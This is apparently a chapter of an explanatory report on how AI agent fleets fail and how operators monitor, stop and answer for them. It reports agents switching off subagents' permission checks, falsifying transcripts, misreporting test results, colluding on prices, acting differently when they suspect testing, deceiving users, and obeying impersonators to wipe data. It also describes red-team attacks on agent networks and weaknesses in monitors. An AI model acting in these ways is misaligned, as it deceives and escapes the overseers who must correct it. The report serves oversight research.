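Better training probably accounts for some of the improvement. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and earned a reward only for accepting failure. The company feared that this was making the model lazy, and its employees found the other version much more usable, so Anthropic released that version. It now considers that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this kind of training had a median score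 of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4 for the released model.

But newer models don't always behave better. In alignment tests, OpenAI's scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users and had trouble staying within its permitted tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The low rates are also harder to interpret because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

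A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would at work because it thinks it is being watched, or worse because it thinks nothing around it is real. In Anthropic's hacking simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The 3.1% could therefore be too low or too high. The drop from 39% to about 3% is large enough that some real improvement is likely, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, often critical of Anthropic's assessments, tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the risk from misaligned behaviour remains low. But the 3.1% is a poor forecast of how often an agent will overstep at work.

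Records of real work avoid some of this difficulty. Anthropic monitored the use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model sometimes started subagents with their permission checks switched off, apparently to finish the user's task. Anthropic detected this in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, but its monitoring may have missed some cases.

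## Failures that arise between agents in a fleet

A fault that spoils one run in 10,000 is a minor nuisance to the owner of a single hourly agent, who will encounter it on average about once every 14 months. A fleet of 200 such agents makes 4,800 runs a day, so its operator should expect a failure about every two days.

### The arithmetic of a fleet

If each run goes wrong with probability *p*, and no run affects any other, the chance that all *n* runs go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This gives:

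```
expected number of failures    = np
chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *n* at 4,800, the operator should expect 0.48 failures a day and has a 38% chance of at least one. To reduce that chance to 1%, the operator would have to cut *p* to about 1 in 480,000.

In practice runs do affect each other, or at least have causes in common. If 200 agents use the same model, the same prompt and the same shared notes, then a bad model update or a wrong note can trip many of them on the same day. Let *r* be the correlation between runs, where 0 means that they fail independently and 1 means that they all fail or all succeed together. The variance, which measures how far the daily count strays from its average, is then:

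```
variance of the number of failures = np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)
```

The average is still *np*, because each run still fails one time in 10,000. Correlation only moves the failures onto the same days. The table shows three fleets with the same average.

| How the runs fail | Average failures per day | Chance of any failure on a given day | Failures on a bad day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently (*r* = 0) | 0.48 | 38% | 3, on about one day in 100 |
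| On one day in 100, a shared fault spoils 1% of runs (*r* ≈ 0.01) | 0.48 | 1% | About 48 |
| On one day in 10,000, a shared fault spoils every run (*r* = 1) | 0.48 | 0.01% | 4,800 |

A correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by about 49. It also makes the fleet look safer than it is. In a month's trial, the fleet with correlated failures has a 74% chance of showing none, while the fleet with independent failures will almost certainly show several. Carlini's compiler project had a mild case of correlated failure when all sixteen agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux kernel.

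### Why copies of one model are weak checks on each other

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 4% of errors will get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 20% will get past both, and the operator will have paid for a second review that catches nothing new. If their misses have a correlation of 0.7, about 15% will get past both.

That 0.7 is a measured value. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70. The factor from the variance formula then gives the number of independent forecasters that the ten copies are worth:

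```
n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4
```

Adding more copies hardly helps because the result can never exceed 1/*r*. The researchers measured 1.5 with 40 agents. Mixing models from different developers lowered the correlation to about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The models were mostly small and the questions concerned popular misconceptions, which may have raised the correlations.

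Larger models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so an operator can't count on the best model from another vendor to give an independent opinion.

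Some reported correlations are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the amount of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, given that some questions are hard for everyone. The reason models agree matters for explaining their errors, but it matters less to an operator, because a fault that both reviewers miss still gets through even if they missed it only because it was hard to see.

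In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether a different model helps as a reviewer by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude. Two fresh reviews by Claude caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a different model caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest non-Claude model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

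*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports more discouraging results. Ten recent models reviewed code that other models had built on false assumptions, mixed with correct versions of the same work. The lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong versions. The strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct versions. The reviewers may have lacked the facts they needed, in which case changing the model won't help. Running the code in a test or checking the original lease provides information that no reviewer had.

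### A framework, and two experiments with live agents

Correlated agents can fail together without ever exchanging a message. Other failures need contact. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort these by the agents' goals:

- **Miscoordination** is a failure to cooperate between agents with the same goal. Two of the office's agents each leave the other to send the insurance form, and nobody sends it.
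- **Conflict** is a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals. The office's agent and the broker's agent haggle over the premium until the old policy lapses.
- **Collusion** is cooperation where people don't want it. Two brokers' agents keep premiums high by not undercutting each other.

The report also lists seven risk factors that can produce any of the three. The two that matter most here are network effects, through which an error in one agent spreads to many, and destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops. The others are private information, selection pressures, problems of commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and security weaknesses. When the report came out in February 2025, groups of advanced agents were still rare, so much of it relied on argument rather than tests. Two teams have since tested live groups.

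Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in *Agents of Chaos*, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, persistent memory and almost unrestricted permission to run commands. The agents shared Discord servers with people and other agents, and twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail. The paper describes eleven cases of failure and five in which the agents resisted. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the cases show what can happen but not how often. People started most of the agents' actions, partly because OpenClaw's timers were faulty at the time.

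Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a larger internal platform. More than 100 always-on agents, each acting for a person, used its forum, direct messages, marketplace and digital wallets. The agents ran on several OpenAI models up to the GPT-5 generation, and a heartbeat woke them every few minutes.

### False information passed on as fact

Suppose the subagent that reads the lease gets the floor area wrong. The lead puts the figure in the form, another subagent uses it to estimate what the furniture is worth, and a reviewer accepts the documents because they agree. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which models this process mathematically, distinguishes repeating a claim from adopting it by building further work on it. It calls the result a false consensus when the share of agents that have adopted the claim passes a threshold and stays there for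 several rounds. By then, fixing the figure in the lead's notes isn't enough, because the estimate was already calculated from the wrong one.

The Microsoft testers deliberately started such a cascade by getting one agent to post a false warning that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudging a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some agents made up evidence, such as a claim that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread a witch hunt, and the others voted it down.

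Checking a claim with other agents doesn't help if their information comes from the same source. In another of Microsoft Research's tests, the attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account told agents about the same invented audit and named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents followed what looked like a careful procedure and handed over details of their private conversations.

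In a milder case reported by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. The agents asked that Discord account whether it was genuine, accepted its answer and congratulated each other on their caution. They correctly concluded that the email was fake, but they would have concluded the same thing if the account had been stolen.

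Contact between agents can also spread useful warnings. One of those two agents refused a researcher's request to move a file, while the other agreed. They later compared summaries without being asked to. The first pointed out that the request looked like an attempt to probe the system, and the second adopted the stricter policy. Elsewhere in the experiment, sharing information did harm. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to keep its rules in an online document that the researcher could edit, a form of memory poisoning. Ash then shared the link with another agent, unprompted, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too.

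A harness could help by attaching the original source to every claim that agents pass on, though neither team tested this. Five agents repeating one email would then count as one source.

### Agents that set each other off

An agent that answers every message can get into an endless exchange with another that does the same, because each reply arrives as a new event. If a message triggers 0.8 replies on average, the exchange dies out, but at an average of 1.2, one message leads to about 38 in the twentieth round.

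In Microsoft Research's test, the attacker sent one agent a message disguised as a relay game. The message asked for private wallet data and told the agent to pass the game on. It went through all six agents in the test group, returned to the first and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes. It used over 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for, and stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

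Shapira and colleagues needed four attempts to get a lasting loop. They first asked an agent called Ash to watch for file changes until there were none, and it sensibly stopped after about three minutes. They then asked it to watch a file that its own checks kept changing, and it started two background programs with no end condition and reported success. In the third attempt, an agent called Flux mistook its own earlier messages for a twin's and posted its source code to compare, but it sorted out the confusion within minutes. In the fourth, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a follow-up question. After nine days they were still exchanging messages and had designed a protocol for coordinating agents.

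The nine-day conversation had used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost $2.40 even at Fable 5.2's price for written tokens. The background programs are more worrying because they keep running after the conversation ends, and the owner may not know they exist. People can also mistake ordinary activity for a loop. Before these attempts, one owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut one down, then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

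### Conflicting orders and unclear responsibility

Shapira and colleagues found that their agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently or most urgently, whereas a person with two managers usually knows which one has the final say.

In one case, a researcher who wasn't Ash's owner gave it a made-up password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After some discussion and with her approval, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner couldn't use the agent's mailbox until he reinstalled it, and the email was still on the provider's server. In another case, a researcher with a fair complaint about privacy rejected each remedy Ash offered until it agreed to leave the chat server altogether, a decision that was reversed by one message from its owner.

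An agent that gives its owner priority must be able to recognise the owner. When an attacker used the owner's display name in an existing channel, the agent Ash noticed that the account number was different and refused. But in a new private channel, Ash accepted the name and followed the attacker's orders to delete its memory and instruction files. The harness could have compared the account number in both channels. Shared agents need checks like this even when there is no attacker. Headlong's agent Audel, for example, told its users about each other's work despite instructions not to.

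It is often hard to say who is to blame for these failures, a problem Hammond and colleagues call accountability diffusion. Blame for the wiped mailbox could fall on the stranger who requested it, the owner who had set no access limits, the developers whose program allowed it or the company whose model complied. Adding more agents makes responsibility harder to trace. In the Microsoft Research case, the owner of the agent that posted the false warning had neither written nor approved it, and nothing in the agents' activity pointed to the attacker.

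### Collusion and conflict

Sellers can collude without talking to each other. If each expects a price cut to start a price war, both may keep prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple learning algorithms could reach such prices, but often only after long training. Language models may do so from the start, since they can reason about how a rival will react.

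*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested collusion between AI sellers in simulated markets. When all the sellers used the same model and valued future profits, prices rose above the benchmark by 22% with DeepSeek-R1 and 57% with a recent closed model. When the sellers were short-sighted, the closed model's prices fell 29% below the benchmark. One agent's written reasoning mentioned avoiding "potential price wars". Sellers of different sizes could also collude, with the larger model setting a price and the smaller one following. Plain-language instructions affected the agents' behaviour, so an owner's wording could prevent collusion or, as with "protect our margins", accidentally encourage it.

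Agents can also come into conflict without malice. If 1,000 personal assistants check a clinic's website every second for a cancelled appointment, each serves its owner faithfully, but together they may bring the site down. This is why Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its owner isn't enough. In *Agents of Chaos*, one agent's attack on another was less spontaneous. Ash emailed Flux to try to get it to shut down because the researcher who controlled Ash's rules had added a "security test day" that called for it.

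### What has happened outside experiments

Most of the evidence comes from tests designed to cause failures. A dash in the table means the studies and incidents described so far include no clear case.

| Failure | In ordinary use | In experiments | Argued from theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many agents failing together | Sixteen compiler agents stuck on one bug | Models choosing the same wrong answers | One shared fault spoiling thousands of runs in a day |
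| False information spreading | — | 42 agents joining in a false accusation | Errors becoming permanent across a whole population of agents |
| Loops | — | A relay message that circulated for 12 minutes | Exchanges that grow with each round |
| Conflicting orders | — | A mailbox wiped at a stranger's request | Fleets pulled in several directions at once |
| Unclear responsibility | The attack on a Matplotlib volunteer by an anonymous operator's agent | A smear that led back to nobody | Harm that no single person caused |
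| Collusion | — | Raised prices in simulated markets | Agents covering for those they should check |
| Conflict | — | One agent trying to shut down another on planted orders | Loyal agents of rival owners harming both |

In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the first eight months of Moltbook, a social network for agents, up to October 6, 2026. About 185,000 agents had posted or commented. The number active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. The site's own count of registered agents was far higher. It was 1.5 million within days and later, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), 2.8 million.

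The posts that made headlines, in which agents founded a religion or declared humanity obsolete, were probably not spontaneous. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the agents' heartbeats to look for human involvement. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at regular intervals, and one prompted by its owner should post irregularly. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's posting intervals by their mean, and classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of six viral episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments.

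The 15.3% figure is probably too low, because an agent that wakes every four hours but posts at random on half of those occasions would score about 0.7 and count as unclear, though no person was involved. Even so, Moltbook can't show how agents behave when left to themselves. It also had few of the long exchanges in which errors could build up. De Marzo and colleagues found that in discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically only three deep.

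The clearest failure on Moltbook was an ordinary security hole that affected every agent at once. In *Hacking Moltbook*, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz report finding a key in the website's code that gave anyone access to the whole database. The database held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained working credentials for other services. The researchers also found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and that people could post as agents.

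Wiz reported the hole on the evening of January 31, and the site finished closing it about three hours later. Until then, an outsider could also rewrite any post. An attacker who added a malicious instruction to a popular post could have reached thousands of agents at their next heartbeat, without any agent having to pass the instruction on.

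## Watching a fleet, stopping it and answering for it

Outside researchers told Moltbook's operators about the hole in their database, but a fleet's operator will usually have to find faults by checking the fleet's own records. The operator will then need a way to stop every agent.

### What an operator can see

The basic record is a log with an entry for every tool call. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) recommends that each entry contain the call's arguments, its result, the time and the agent's identity. A trace links the entries from one run, including those of its subagents. If the office's fleet sends the insurance form too early, the owner can follow the trace from the email to the subagent that sent it, and then to the lead agent's instruction.

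| What the operator sees | What it contains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Each tool call and its result | Why the agent acted |
| Trace | The order and connections of the calls in one run | Anything that happened outside the harness |
| Alerts | Events that match a rule or look suspicious to a monitor | Problems nobody anticipated |
| Spending | Tokens and money used by each agent | Cheap mistakes, such as one wrong email |
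| Summaries by another model | A short account of many runs | Whatever that model left out |

The log should be somewhere the agents can't change it. Ge recommends a store that accepts new entries but never alters old ones, and criticises OpenClaw for keeping its logs, as of March 2026, in an ordinary folder. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, METR and the safety group Redwood Research examined the agents' transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

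Summaries also need checking against records that no model wrote. Anthropic did this when it had a model label Claude Code sessions by type of work. In more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code, the automatic records showed code changes. The office owner could check a morning summary that mentions three sent emails against the mail server's count.

### Why one person can't read everything

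The fleet of 200 hourly agents makes 4,800 runs a day. If a person spends one minute on each, reading them all takes 80 hours, or a full working day for ten people. One person can read a tenth of them. If one run in 10,000 is bad, that person will come across a bad run about every three weeks, and nine out of ten bad runs will go unread.

A minute per run is also optimistic. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the evidence from the Hugging Face incident as about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. If every transcript had been that long, one person reading full time would have needed more than 30 years.

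METR's investigators therefore had AI do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000. They had to ask OpenAI to raise their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. They also worried about whether they could trust one AI's reports about another, a reasonable concern because models tend to make the same mistakes.

An operator can instead have a monitor flag suspicious runs and read only those. In the fleet of 200, a monitor that catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will raise about 48 false alarms a day and one real alarm every two days or so. An operator who can investigate ten alarms a day needs a monitor that wrongly flags no more than about one good run in 500.

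Ge's results show the same problem even when attacks are far more common. If one tool call in 100 were malicious, only 22.7% of the calls flagged by the best locally run model would be real attacks. An operator who finds that most alarms are false may start to dismiss them, as people do with permission prompts.

### Review at fixed points

Operators can also let agents work freely and check the results just before they take effect. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a fleet of Claude agents that maintains eight of Holloran's software projects. Five times a day, a Mac mini starts a lead agent, which works through a fixed list of priorities. Broken projects come first, then proposed changes that fail their tests, then Holloran's comments on earlier changes, then open requests. Subagents write the code and open pull requests, which only Holloran merges.

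The agents use their own GitHub account, which can open a pull request but can't approve or merge one. The rule therefore holds even if a model ignores its instructions. Several other rules protect Holloran's time:

- A separate model reviews each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, and the subagent keeps revising until the reviewer finds no issues.
- A pull request doesn't ask for Holloran's review until every automatic test has passed.
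- Each pull request lists the checks that ran and any findings the agent chose to skip, with reasons. Holloran reads the skipped findings first.
- If a decision belongs to him, the lead agent writes it in a file of numbered questions and doesn't guess.

One run in November opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. If he spent four uninterrupted hours reviewing all 36, each got less than seven minutes on average. He doesn't report how many merged changes later turned out to be faulty, so it's hard to tell whether he merged so many because the work was good or because he reviewed it too quickly to find the faults.

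The fleet has also written 98 notes on what went wrong and how to avoid it, some of which correct earlier notes. The problems included subagents reporting that tests had passed when the test servers showed otherwise, and access tokens leaking into transcripts. A complete log of an agent's work may therefore contain its passwords, which is a reason to restrict who can read it.

Fixed review points suit code because a pull request can wait until morning. They also suit the insurance form, which the agent can leave as a draft. They work less well for a fleet that answers customers all night, because customers would have to wait for someone to review every reply.

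### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

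Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work between one stop and the next. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder interpreted the same figures less generously, saying that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

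Users' reasons for interrupting partly support the second reading. They interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to prevent a dangerous action. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions help people supervise it, at least when someone is there to answer.

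The study's approval and interruption rates come from interactive sessions, so they are weak evidence about overnight work in general. The median turn in those sessions lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in 1,000 lasted about 45 minutes or more.

The data on customers' agents covers more kinds of work. Of nearly a million tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the calls, and in checks it tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

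An operator with limited staff time could have people review only the irreversible calls. If each of the fleet's 4,800 daily runs makes 20 tool calls, that is 96,000 calls, of which about 770 would be irreversible at the 0.8% rate. At 30 seconds each, one person could review them in about six and a half hours. But the share would be much higher in a fleet that mostly sends emails, and few people could stay alert through 770 reviews. The operator would do better to narrow the list further, for example to payments, deletions and messages to new recipients.

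### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI has to watch a very large number of internal agents. In March 2026, its system reviewed sessions only after they had ended, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. A GPT-5.4 model read the agents' tool calls and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people. Reviewing finished sessions can reveal a pattern of bad behaviour, but it can't stop an action in the session under review. If an always-on agent's session never really ends, such a monitor would also need another point to start reading.

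OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with four automatic layers. Layer 0 uses activation probes to look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Layer 1 is a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. Human responders come last and are meant to step in before an incident gets worse.

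Adding a second monitor can make the false alarms manageable. If it dismissed 95% of the 48 daily false alarms in the fleet of 200, two or three a day would remain. If it also passed on 95% of the real alarms, the two monitors together would catch about 90% of bad runs. The benefit is smaller if both make the same mistakes, so it probably helps that probes and reviewers use different evidence.

In a passage that Henry quotes, OpenAI writes that its current monitoring would have detected the early activity in the July incident and paged its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own estimate about an incident it had already studied, so it is weaker evidence than detecting a new incident would be.

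Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report several weaknesses in the monitoring as of July 21. OpenAI now also monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Monitoring may also get harder, because some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI has already reported a "substantial decrease" in how well reasoning can be monitored in GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots.

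In an OpenAI simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, as OpenAI's other tests suggest. But if the monitor relied on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could also be because Astra's reasoning is harder to interpret. OpenAI considers alignment its main protection against such behaviour and uses monitoring to see what its models do.

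### Stopping a fleet completely

Suppose an alert at 3 a.m. shows that the office's agents are emailing clients the wrong bank details. The owner closes the harness's main process and the emails stop, but they may start again a few minutes later.

The features that let an always-on agent recover from a crash can also keep it running after a careless shutdown. The operating system may restart the process automatically. In a system with several workers, another can take over an interrupted job when its lease runs out. A delivery queue will retry messages the agent had already written, and subagents in other containers may still be running.

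A complete stop has seven parts:

1. End the active runs with a control outside the conversation, because a chat message may wait until the current run is over. Tool calls that the harness has already sent may still take effect, so the operator should note any without a recorded result.
2. Stop the subagents and any background programs that the agents started. The trace shows which ones exist.
3. Cancel the timers, including heartbeats and scheduled jobs. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, found that OpenClaw could respond to the same request for a reminder either by creating a scheduled job or by editing its heartbeat file, so the operator has to check both.
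4. Hold the queued events and outgoing messages without deleting them. Some are legitimate, and clients will keep writing during the stop.
5. Revoke the credentials at the services that issued them. Deleting them from the agent's computer isn't enough, because copies may exist elsewhere.
6. Preserve the logs, transcripts and memory files by copying them before anything restarts.
7. Undo what the agents did, or compensate for it where undoing is impossible.

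The operator doesn't have to follow this order. Revoking credentials also cuts off agents the operator has forgotten, so it should come first in a fast-moving incident. Revoking them is much easier if the agents have their own accounts, because revoking a shared login locks out the owner too. Ge recommends giving agents only short-lived tokens with the minimum permissions for the current task, so that any token the operator overlooks expires by itself.

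Some actions are easy to undo, such as deleting a file that has a backup or changing code that has an earlier saved version. But a sent email needs a second one to correct it, and a payment may need an urgent call to the bank. When actions depended on one another, it is usually safest to undo the latest first. If an agent registered a false supplier, placed an order and paid for it, the owner should try to recover the money and then cancel the order before deleting the supplier's record, because both steps may require that record.

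Before restarting the fleet, the operator has to find the cause of the problem. An agent with a poisoned note still in its memory may repeat the action at its first heartbeat. The operator should also go through the held events, because a reminder held since 3 a.m. may be wrong by noon.

It makes sense to rehearse all this on a quiet day by stopping the fleet and watching for an hour to see whether anything still makes a tool call, sends a message or spends money. An hour is long enough to catch a half-hourly heartbeat, but not a weekly job, so the operator also needs a list of every timer.

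### What an investigator can recover

Gruber and Hilgert installed a February 2026 version of OpenClaw on a virtual machine, gave it a series of tasks and compared copies of the disk taken before and after each one. This showed which files each kind of activity changed. Most of the evidence was in one hidden folder, and the transcripts were the most informative source.

| Question | What the disk contains | What may be missing |
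|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Each tool call, paired with its result | Later effects at outside services |
| Did anyone ask for it? | Users' messages, and a history of scheduled jobs | A clear distinction in subagents' transcripts, where the parent agent's orders look like a user's |
| What could it do? | Settings, with backups of earlier versions | A reliable list of the tools available at the time |
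| What did it know? | Memory files, and any edits the agent made to them | The exact text the model read before it acted |
| Why did it act? | The model's reasoning, if the provider supplies it | The full reasoning, since some providers supply only a summary |

Some of this evidence disappears quickly. When OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old, so an owner who restarts it to investigate a problem may delete relevant evidence. By default, records in its list of subagents become eligible for deletion after an hour. Transcripts last longer, and when a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the file. Version 2.0 has since moved sessions into a database, so investigators will have to look for them there.

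Records like these could settle some disputes about earlier incidents. OpenClaw marks each compaction in the transcript, so Yue's transcript should show whether one happened between her instruction and the first deletion. The anonymous operator whose agent wrote a post attacking a Matplotlib volunteer denied ordering it, and the messages on the operator's disk could show whether that is true.

Replaying an incident is less conclusive with AI agents than with ordinary software. Gruber and Hilgert couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically twice, even when they held fixed everything they could control. A single replay can therefore show that an explanation is plausible, but can't prove it. Anthropic's investigators dealt with this by replaying their incidents many times and comparing rates.

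### Who answers for an agent's actions

An agent can't pay damages, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's actions into those the user directly ordered, those the agent inferred from an ambiguous request, those it started by itself, and those that can't be classified from the evidence. An owner who orders a harmful act is the obvious person to blame. When the agent acts on its own initiative, the operator who gave it access, the harness's developer and the model's maker may share responsibility.

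Outside services often can't tell that an agent is involved unless it has its own account, like the one Holloran's agents use. The account also has to be traceable to someone responsible, as the Matplotlib case showed. A useful identity would therefore show which agent is acting, for whom, with what powers and until when. Ge found no system of tokens limited in this way in the March version of OpenClaw.

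Under the U.S. federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract doesn't become invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. If an agent orders 500 parts overnight, its owner probably can't get out of the contract just because they were asleep. It's less clear whether the owner is bound if a stranger's email misled the agent into placing the order, since the parties could dispute whether the action is attributable to the owner.

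The European Union's AI Act, which is taking effect in stages, regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. Liu notes that the Act's term "AI system" roughly corresponds to the model, harness and application together. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the Act requires automatic logs and a way for a person to interrupt the system. Organisations that use such systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, so OpenClaw's 24-hour runtime logs would be poorly suited to this requirement. An agent that fills in an insurance form for the office that runs it would probably not count as high-risk, even if it used the same model and harness as one that screens applicants.

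EU countries also have until December 9, 2026, to put a revised product liability directive into national law. The directive treats software as a product, so a developer may have to compensate people if a defect injures them or destroys their personal data. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This could protect volunteers who write a harness, but the exemption would not cover a company that sells a service built on it.

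China's government acted more directly, restricting OpenClaw in state bodies and banks in March 2026, citing excessive energy use and the risk that the agent would delete or leak data. Meanwhile, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres were announcing plans to build an industry around OpenClaw. The restrictions reduce harm in sensitive offices but don't settle who pays when something goes wrong elsewhere.

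In a framework for the United Nations University, Liu proposes regulating the harness itself. He recommends that institutions document which tools an agent has, which actions need approval, how it stores credentials, and what happens to its records during compaction. It should be possible to interrupt, resume and reverse actions that change something. Regulators and public buyers would demand more evidence of safety for riskier uses, and would treat skills and plugins as part of the software supply chain. These are one researcher's recommendations, not official UN policy, but a government or company can write them into a purchase contract without waiting for a new law.
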